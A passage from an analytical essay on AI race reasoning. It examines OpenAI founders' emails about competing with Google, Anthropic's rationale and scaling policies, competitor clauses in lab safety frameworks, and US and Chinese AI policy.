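The founders' estimates of what they would need to stay competitive rose steeply between 2015 and 2020. The figures below come from the emails, the trial exhibits and Brockman's notes, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | An announced commitment of $1 billion, not $100 million (Musk) | To avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook |
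| July 2017 | 5,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, instead of 600 (Sutskever) | Google Brain, a second Google lab, had an estimated 100,000 |
| November 2017 | $10 billion eventually (Brockman and Sutskever) | To pay for building AGI |
| December 2018 | "Billions per year immediately" (Musk) | To have any chance of mattering beside Google |
| October 2020 | "Many billions of dollars" (Altman) | To compete with DeepMind |

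The actual budget was far smaller. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, nearly all of it from donations.

Part of the rise had a technical cause. Sutskever explained in June 2017 that researchers had only recently learned to run one large experiment across hundreds of chips, so the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times bigger. His reading of the field was sound and didn't depend on fear of Google. But the need for money was less immediate than the founders suggested. Brockman wrote in his notes from November 2017 that OpenAI could use at most $150 million in 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

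Musk had begun to doubt the nonprofit a year earlier. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that a nonprofit might have been the wrong choice because its "sense of urgency is not as high". In July 2017 he sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, adding that this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit company starting in 2018, followed by a government project at some later point.

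The conclusion doesn't follow very well. If China would obtain whatever OpenAI developed, then developing it faster would also help China. Better security would have been a more natural response, and a government project might have provided some. But in the emails, the new rival serves mainly as an argument for a change the founders were already discussing.

By January 2018 Musk thought that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote the next day that OpenAI could compete only by merging with Tesla, his car company, and that even then its chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

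Of everything in the OpenAI record, this comes closest to the choice that prospect theory associates with risk seeking, between a sure loss and a long shot. A long shot can still be a good bet, depending on how much the attempt endangers everyone else. In the expected-value model above, if Google is certain to build AGI, its victory would be worth 0.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it builds alone, then staying out is worth 0.45. A newcomer with an even chance of coming first should join as long as that raises the total risk to no more than 40 percent. If its chance of coming first is only 5 percent, the limit falls to about 14 percent. Musk's pessimism about OpenAI's chances was therefore a reason to worry more about any danger it added. The model leaves out the possibility that a counterweight might make Google behave better without beating it.

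Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, saw part of this problem. In an email that Musk endorsed, he warned that a lab that couldn't compete but published its research "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. This had already happened by July 2017, when Sutskever told Musk that Google's DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms for a prominent result. Sutskever listed this as part of the previous two weeks' progress.

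Brockman wanted OpenAI to set limits on how it raced. In January 2018 he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and proposed telling people that OpenAI's outlook was "better red than dead". This reversed the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" and made losing to the rival the acceptable outcome. He proposed the message partly for recruits and the public, as a way to keep the moral high ground, which he called "our biggest tool".

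The draft Charter that Altman sent Musk in April 2018 made the idea more specific. If a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. This would address the race argument by removing a competitor at the most dangerous moment. However, OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival shared its values, and its founders had decided at the outset that Google did not. The draft also stated that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

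### Whether Google would have done it anyway

Google was well ahead in machine learning in 2015. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed that Google was by far the dominant player, in pre-trial testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at around $250 million, excluding computing, while Google's parent company earned about $20 billion. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

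DeepMind had been pursuing general AI since 2010, so it was not reacting to OpenAI. The premise that a rival would build it anyway was therefore stronger here than it was for Germany in 1942 or for Soviet missiles in 1958. Musk also doubted that anyone could talk Google out of pursuing general AI. In February 2018 his adviser Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow down DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and he replied that he doubted he could "in a meaningful way".

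The premise also includes the claim that holding back would make no difference, for which the founders had less evidence. Even if Google was sure to build AGI eventually, a new competitor could change when that happened. OpenAI bid up the salaries of the few people who could do the work. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman expected DeepMind to make massive counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. OpenAI also published methods that others used. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, and Google, which had kept similar chatbots from the general public, launched its own within months.

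The release of ChatGPT is strong evidence that OpenAI sped up AI products and the investment that followed them, but weaker evidence that it sped up the underlying research. Karpathy and Sutskever believed that progress came mainly from computing power, and Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. If they were right, another lab would have reached similar results once chips were cheap enough. Without OpenAI, a delay of one to three years seems plausible, but nobody can measure it. The value of that delay would have depended on how people used the time.

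### Belief, cause and other motives

The emails are good evidence that the founders believed the argument, because most were written in private and before the decisions in question. Altman was still comparing OpenAI to DeepMind in 2020, and Musk donated at least $38 million (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Altman's first email is slightly weaker evidence, because he was pitching to Musk, who was rich and already afraid of AI. Musk's message to Neuralink is better evidence, since he had nothing to gain from persuading its readers.

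It is harder to show that the argument caused the decision. Musk gave the jury a different explanation: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly meant that Musk unfairly favoured humans over digital life. The remark may have supported the race argument by suggesting to Musk that Google's leadership didn't care whether humanity survived, or it may simply have offended him. He was testifying eleven years later, in a case that depended on OpenAI having been a charity.

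OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the race with Google (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A lawyer's opening statement isn't evidence, but the two sides disagreed about almost everything else and still both put Google at the centre of Musk's motives.

The 2017 negotiations come closest to testing how much beating Google mattered to OpenAI's founders. They all wanted to catch Google and agreed that they needed a for-profit company to do it, but they could not agree on who would control it. Altman testified that Musk first asked for 90 percent of the equity, according to Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. In OpenAI's account, Musk also said he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. If beating Google had mattered most to him, he could have accepted a smaller share. But he may have believed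 that only his own control would keep the project safe, in which case he was applying the founders' argument about Google to his own partners.

Money probably mattered little at the start. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 and some stock. By 2017 this had changed, and Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" Brockman wrote in notes quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. People rarely invent such admissions, so they deserve more weight than the mission statements.

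Status also appears as a motive. Brockman looked forward to outperforming Musk at fundraising, "something he's great at". An undated note in the court papers contains the line "being the Kings of AI is not so bad", shortly after one about having to "get there first". PC Gamer attributes the note to Altman, but it reads like a record of a conversation, so someone else may have written or said the line. The evidence for curiosity comes mostly from tone. In his updates to Musk, Sutskever described robot hands and game-playing bots with obvious delight, and he called one training method "magical". Rotblat thought curiosity was the most common reason his colleagues stayed at Los Alamos, and AI researchers are probably not very different.

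The argument probably caused Musk's decision in 2015, because without a fear of Google he had little reason to fund a nonprofit AI lab. The case is much weaker for the researchers he paid, and for the company after 2019. By early 2023 OpenAI had the most famous AI product in the world and Google was trying to catch up. If the only aim had been to prevent a Google monopoly, OpenAI could have slowed down. It kept going, and by then it could cite other rivals, including Musk, who founded a competing company, xAI, that year.

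### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic began in 2021 with seven co-founders from OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who became its chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Musk says they left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Dario Amodei has said, more mildly, that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue one's own. Either reason would explain why they left, but not why they started another company to build frontier AI rather than a research institute or a campaign for regulation.

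Anthropic gave its reasons for building frontier models in a 2023 essay. *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that many of the worst problems might appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers need such models to work on. It also argues that a company at the frontier can influence its competitors and governments. Training the models costs a great deal, so the company has to sell products.

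The research argument is fairly strong, since nobody can study how a highly capable model deceives its testers without having one. But researchers could get access to models that others build, though this would depend on the goodwill of companies they might not trust. They could also work on models slightly behind the frontier, but would then miss whatever appears only in the newest models. These drawbacks have to be weighed against the effect of adding another competitor. OpenAI had already claimed in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, so Anthropic's founders were repeating OpenAI's reasoning, with OpenAI as one of the rivals.

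Amodei hopes for what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safer practice, gains customers or recruits from it, and the others copy it to keep up. The best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. They may have been copying Anthropic, but the British government had also been pressing companies to publish such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023.

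Anthropic also once held back a model, to its own disadvantage. It had trained the first version of its model Claude by the summer of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. The episode shows that Anthropic was willing to act on its worry about acceleration. It also supports the inevitability premise, because Anthropic's restraint delayed the first popular chatbot only slightly.

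Critics reply that every lab founded to make the race safer has added another competitor. Musk came close to agreeing in July 2026, when he told The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, but that this had sped up the race he had hoped to slow. The News International reports that he cited Anthropic's split from OpenAI and its later success as evidence. He had also called Anthropic the front-runner that month and said of his earlier view of the company, "I was clearly wrong", according to *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026).

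Musk runs a competing lab and planned to appeal against the dismissal of his lawsuit, so he had reasons to criticise what OpenAI became. But he was describing a failure of his own plan, which makes his judgment more credible than an ordinary attack on a rival. It still doesn't settle whether founding OpenAI was a mistake. Without OpenAI, many of the same researchers might have stayed at Google. Someone who thinks a single dominant lab is the greatest danger could accept a faster race among several labs to avoid that.

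The companies have mostly not addressed whether their presence in the race made the world safer. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman argued at the trial that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money. That explains how OpenAI stayed in the race, but not whether the world was safer with OpenAI in it. Anthropic's founding argument is that powerful AI is coming regardless and that careful developers should be at the frontier when it arrives. This argument works only if Anthropic's presence didn't make powerful AI arrive much sooner.

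By September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower development, and Musk and Altman backed him, according to *Musk and Altman back Anthropic chief's call to slow AI race* (Ingham, 2026). But in November Musk mocked Anthropic, saying it could create the superintelligence it fears. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then agreed to pay Musk's company SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in a computing deal. The deal, worth $15 billion a year, gives Musk a direct financial interest in Anthropic's growth.

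### Competitors in the safety rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release, depending on how dangerous its capabilities are. The April 2025 version added a rule about competitors. OpenAI's public summary, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". A year later, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

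The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets several conditions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this, judge that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", which it says is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

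The stated reason is that a rival's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. This is a careful form of the replacement excuse, because the reason given is only that strict safeguards achieve less when the same help is available elsewhere. It does not include losing customers or a lead.

Whether this is a good reason depends on the danger. If a rival's model already gives anyone who asks full instructions for making a pathogen, a refusal from OpenAI's model prevents little harm. It is a bad reason when the danger is a model that escapes human control, because each such model adds its own risk. If a rival's model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI releases another with an independent 5 percent chance, the total risk rises to almost 10 percent. The clause covers all the categories the framework tracks, including AI that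 can improve itself. The condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from using the clause when its model would add a risk of its own, but OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the condition is met.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The requirement to stay more protective limits the damage. Two companies with the same rule could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other. Both could still lower them to just above the level of the least careful developer, which may have no such rule.

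Anthropic's policy has changed more than OpenAI's. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready in time, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI added its clause, Anthropic added a broader exception. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little risk. It would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

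In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research and influence the field. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it has a clear lead and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

The new reasoning is correct if rivals will race regardless of what Anthropic does. In a stag hunt, though, a promise to hold back is also a signal to the others. No competitor had matched Anthropic's promise in more than two years, so the signal had not worked, and keeping the promise might have achieved little more. The narrower commitment resembles Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead for safety. It applies when a company has a lead and loses least by delaying, but gives no protection when two companies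 are level, which is when each has the most reason to cut corners.

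## American strategy and what China is doing

For nearly a decade, American officials have justified military spending, export controls on chips and lighter regulation of AI by arguing that America is in a race with China. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a version of this argument he often hears from people worried about AI safety. They say America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. He adds that many people in the industry defend American strategy on these grounds just after admitting that they aren't China experts.

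### The claim in American documents

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The goal still comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI, according to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026). The table lists the main American responses and the claim about losing that went with each. Most of the wording comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* and from *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

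| Who and when | The claim | The action |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, after the 2017 plan | America was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" | More military AI. The Pentagon's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" | Advice to multiply Pentagon AI spending by five, fund more research and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment |
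| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | China was racing towards AGI, as one commissioner told Reuters | Advice to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI |
| White House AI Action Plan, July 2025 | America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" | Fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" | An order to put AI into a variety of military systems |

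The two commissions could only advise, and they did not get everything they asked for. The 2021 commission wanted Pentagon AI spending to grow fivefold, but the Pentagon's AI budget requests slightly more than doubled.

The 2024 commission went furthest, because it treated AGI itself as the prize. Its model was the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Germany, although Germany was not close to building a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars mostly reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has many uses besides weapons. Toby Ord, whose work is included in the review, argues that key ideas would leak even from a project as secret as Los Alamos. Rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time for safety work at the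 end. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues did not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race in AI.

Some of these claims are framed as gains. The Action Plan opens with dominance and the "broad economic and military benefits" that would follow. Those are gains unless the reader already regards dominance as America's normal position. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, used a much purer loss frame when he warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". He and the Trump administration agreed on little else, so belief in the race doesn't seem to depend on either frame.

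The Pentagon line, issued by Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, compares two risks without quantifying either. The comparison could hold for software that sorts supply requests but not for software that picks targets, where a mistake can kill people. The wording also favours speed, because "imperfect alignment" is a mild name for AI that does something its commanders didn't intend. An official could describe much the same risk as weapons that don't follow orders.

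### What America would lose

Officials have meant different things by "losing". Under President Biden, several AI policymakers came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever built it first would permanently dominate everyone else. In a January 2025 passage quoted by Transformer, Axios reporters wrote that Biden's top officials brought every background conversation back to China and designed each step to stop it from reaching AGI first.

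*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, once AI can do AI research, the leader improves faster than anyone else, so its lead keeps growing. The leader then uses AI to develop weapons that can disarm its rivals cheaply. The doctrine also assumes that the leader stays in control of its AI. People who accept the forecast but doubt that assumption expect humanity to go extinct or permanently lose power instead.

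Some of President Trump's advisers rejected the forecast. Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as the world running on American technology, so losing would mostly mean selling less of it. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still held the older view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Bessent had described losing AI to China as the end of everything, because a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan added that nuclear security specialists find that claim very hard to believe.

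The two kinds of loss would justify very different risks. Suppose a rival was 90 percent likely to build. In the expected-value model above, if a Chinese victory meant permanent subjugation and was worth 0.2, an unbiased government would accept up to a 68 percent risk of catastrophe. If a Chinese victory meant lost sales and was worth 0.9, the limit would be about 17 percent. An official who talks about the race without saying which loss is at stake can make a policy about market share seem as urgent as preventing subjugation.

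The Biden and Trump administrations both claimed that the United States was in an AI race with China, but their policies differed. Biden's executive order required AI companies to report on safety. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and the day the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones with far less computing power than people assumed they needed. Sacks then argued that R1 showed Trump had been right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies". But the alarm about R1 built up over the following days, when, according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), Schumer told the Senate that people were calling the release AI's "Sputnik moment". The alarm therefore can't have caused Trump's decision, although it made the decision easier to defend. Trump's officials also cite the race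 to justify permitting chip sales to China, although Biden's officials cited it to justify restricting them.

### The China argument against regulation

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in April 2018, when senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had been trying to win the Chinese government's favour.

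In 2024, opponents used the China argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but the main reason he gave was that it regulated models by their size and cost, not by how people used them, so it would be hard to show that fear of China led to the veto.

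The next target was state regulation in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The head of a technology trade group called the ban important in the race with China, and a lobbyist said a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that in September Senator Ted Cruz, who had backed the ban, still wanted to put beating China ahead of regulation. In December Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

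The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules may be expensive for a company to follow. But a single federal safety law would also solve that problem, and the ban's supporters did not pair the ban with one. Vice President J. D. Vance objected more broadly, worrying that if America paused AI development for safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

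Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that each month gained is worth more to national security than removing any risk through oversight. Abiri argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows innovation, and that deregulation makes the country safer on balance.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence that a lead can shrink quickly, but a country can be close in scores and still be many months behind. In 2026 DeepSeek's founder still estimated that his company was 12 to 18 months behind the United States.

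Abiri is less convincing on regulation and innovation. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, and one review among his sources finds that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. That suggests a safety rule probably wouldn't cripple the AI industry, which is a weaker conclusion than his claim that good regulation often speeds up innovation.

His third point is the strongest. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a country that drops its safeguards to gain speed will soon face others with the same capabilities. A defender of deregulation could reply that the capabilities will spread anyway, so America should at least have them first. Having them first helps against cyberattacks, because the country with the better tools can repair its systems before an attack, but it doesn't help with an AI that nobody can control.

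The length of the lead also gives a rough idea of how much a safety rule would shorten it. If the lead is 12 to 18 months, a test that delayed each American release by one month would shorten it by 6 to 8 percent, provided the delays didn't accumulate. Someone could still oppose the rule because the test was useless, but it would be a large exaggeration to say "we will lose to China" because of it.

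### Interest and belief

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim studied how technology companies spread the China argument. In her summary of the study for Transformer, Liu describes companies that used the argument to support different requests. Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI company Scale, told Congress that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan and linked every proposal to China, including looser copyright rules for training data.

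Liu also retells a New Yorker story about 2017, the year OpenAI's founders decided they needed billions of dollars. Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

Companies clearly had reasons to promote the argument, but how much difference they made is harder to show. Scale might have won its contract without mentioning China, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to watch the Chinese military. Liu discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that helped shape Biden's policy on China, so the publication isn't a complete outsider.

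Liu accepts that many of the people who make the argument also believe it. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that investors and defence companies are motivated mostly by profit, but finds in the early writings of Altman and Dario Amodei a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all and that an adversary might win. Werner also believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, but she thinks the rhetoric makes that outcome more likely.

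People who gain from a claim can still be right about it. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy gained from low estimates of Soviet missiles, and their estimates were the closest to the truth. The rivalry with China is real in many respects. The defence publisher Janes reports that China's new five-year plan prioritises military AI and uncrewed systems. By March 2026 Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one index, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). None of this shows that China is racing to AGI, the claim that matters most for Thompson's argument.

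### What the Chinese government has planned

China's main AI policy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council set out in detail in August 2025. The goal is to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035, according to the translators of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) gives a target of reaching 90 percent of the economy by 2030. According to Liu, the policy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government's most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with an ageing population.

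China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, says the government intends to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A forum post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* gives the original Chinese and notes that the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The post's title is too strong, because exploring paths doesn't commit the government to any of them, and the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which might be just a model that does many jobs.

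Caixin's commentator found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese companies were doing. The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* finds that the plan emphasizes practical use more than frontier research. But MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. The government seems to think of leading in AI mainly as using it widely and making it without foreign help.

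A government could keep an AGI programme out of its published plans, as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons. Its use of computing power is better evidence than those plans, because a national AGI project would need an enormous amount of computing power in a few places. Liu reports no concerted effort to centralise computing power.

China also discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration allowed their sale. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* argues that a country in an all-out race to AGI would buy every chip it could get. But a government that expected a long contest might also refuse the chips, to secure customers for its own chipmakers. The refusal is evidence against a sprint to AGI in the next few years, but only weak evidence about China's aims in the 2030s.

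### What Chinese companies are trying to build

The evidence about companies changed in July 2026, when someone leaked the transcript of a May meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, notes that DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript. 李 and 温 (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper article *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it.

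Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on AGI and treats its products as by-products. He expects today's agents to be followed by models that keep learning, then by a "singularity" at which a model can develop its own successor, and finally by robots. Apart from the robots, this is close to what American companies expect. Liang may have overstated the focus on AGI because it appeals to some investors, but he also told them that full commercialisation was a long way off, which he had little reason to make up.

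Liang's company, DeepSeek, is far from having the means. He said it had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the American amount, according to *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), 凤凰网科技's selection of quotations from the transcript of a funding meeting. In June DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first round of outside funding, according to 林's *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (2026). Liang put in about two-fifths of it himself.

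Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend as much as DeepSeek raised in about four days. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years, or $18 billion a year, while the four American companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026 alone. Wang may have had a narrower measure in mind when he told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the US, but among the largest companies, the American ones planned to spend far more.

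Chinese companies may still want AGI. To conclude from this that they don't would reverse the missile-gap error, in which American analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted everything their factories could build. Liang says that he believes in scaling and that a lack of resources limits the size of his models. Export controls and a shortage of capital hold back his spending, whatever his ambition.

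Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, names AGI as its goal, and that other Chinese companies have told shareholders about their work on AI that improves itself. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously, though Thompson thinks people who hold the opposite view are becoming less confident. Many Chinese scientists still expect AGI to need a body and experience of the physical world, which would delay it. They may believe this for scientific reasons, or because it suits a country with plenty of robots and too few chips.

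The state has begun to invest in these companies. China's national AI fund joined DeepSeek's June funding round, alongside Tencent and the battery maker CATL, so the Chinese government now partly owns a company whose founder says he wants nothing but AGI. The sum is small by American standards, and the government may just want a strong domestic supplier of models. Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" is harder to defend after 2026 than it was before.

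Beijing's position may also be changing. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave what ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* calls his most substantive speech on AI so far, days after Moonshot released a powerful new model. The article leaves open whether the government will keep letting companies publish such models, restrict access to the most dangerous ones, or take over the industry.

### Whether China would carry on alone

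The race argument doesn't depend on China racing today. In the expected-value model, a chance of about 34 percent that the rival would build was enough to favor building. A reader could accept the account above of China's cautious five-year plan and still put the chance higher because of Chinese companies.

But the important question is whether China would build AGI without an American programme, and Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. Chorzempa says that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers and expect the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first. Arbel and Tokson give several examples of how knowledge spreads between companies. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but others now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Anthropic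 has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own models on the answers.

If Chinese companies are 12 to 18 months behind and learn partly by copying American ones, an American slowdown would first let them close the gap and then leave them with less to copy. Nobody knows how fast they would progress after that. They have developed methods of their own, so they wouldn't stop, but they would still be short of chips. The weak version of the inevitability premise, that somebody in China would eventually build AGI, is probably true. The strong version, that China would build it equally soon whatever the Americans did, looks false.

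Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the race has no finish line, because any lead will soon disappear. They concede that self-improving AI could make a lead last, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. I would trust this part of their case least if I were a government official, because AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies.

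American talk of a race may affect what China does. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. One remark is thin evidence, but it fits what we would expect in a stag hunt.

### The same fear in China and Europe

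China's 2017 plan was partly a response to a foreign shock. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese player Ke Jie, then the best in the world. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. The plan appeared two months after Ke Jie's defeat, too soon for that defeat to have inspired it, though Lee Sedol's may have. American officials then read the plan as a threat.

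The Chinese version of the fear is mostly about dependence. The researcher Meicen Sun told MIT FutureTech that five years before the 2026 plan, Chinese science officials were still worried about falling too far behind the United States. American limits on chip sales gave them a more specific worry. Liu and Widder compared official and public reactions to DeepSeek's release of R1 in both countries, and found that the state news agency Xinhua celebrated it as an arrival out of nowhere that had broken a technological blockade. Engineers on the Chinese site Zhihu cheered too, but pointed out that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's software. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati names self-reliance as one of Beijing's two main aims, along with spreading AI through the economy. A country can pursue self-reliance without wanting to be first to AGI, though the two may look the same from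 Washington.

Europe's fear is closer to the Chinese one than to the American. European leaders worry about losing sovereignty, meaning that European governments and companies would depend on American or Chinese models, chips and data centres, and would have little say when a supplier changed its terms. They mostly don't claim that they are about to lose a lead in frontier AI, since they don't have one. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission committed to making Europe "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence", a phrase that Abiri quotes, and planned large public computing centres. This fear has also weakened regulation. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly to improve competitiveness. Owning the hardware reduces dependence on foreign suppliers, but looser rules help American companies in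 Europe at least as much as European ones.

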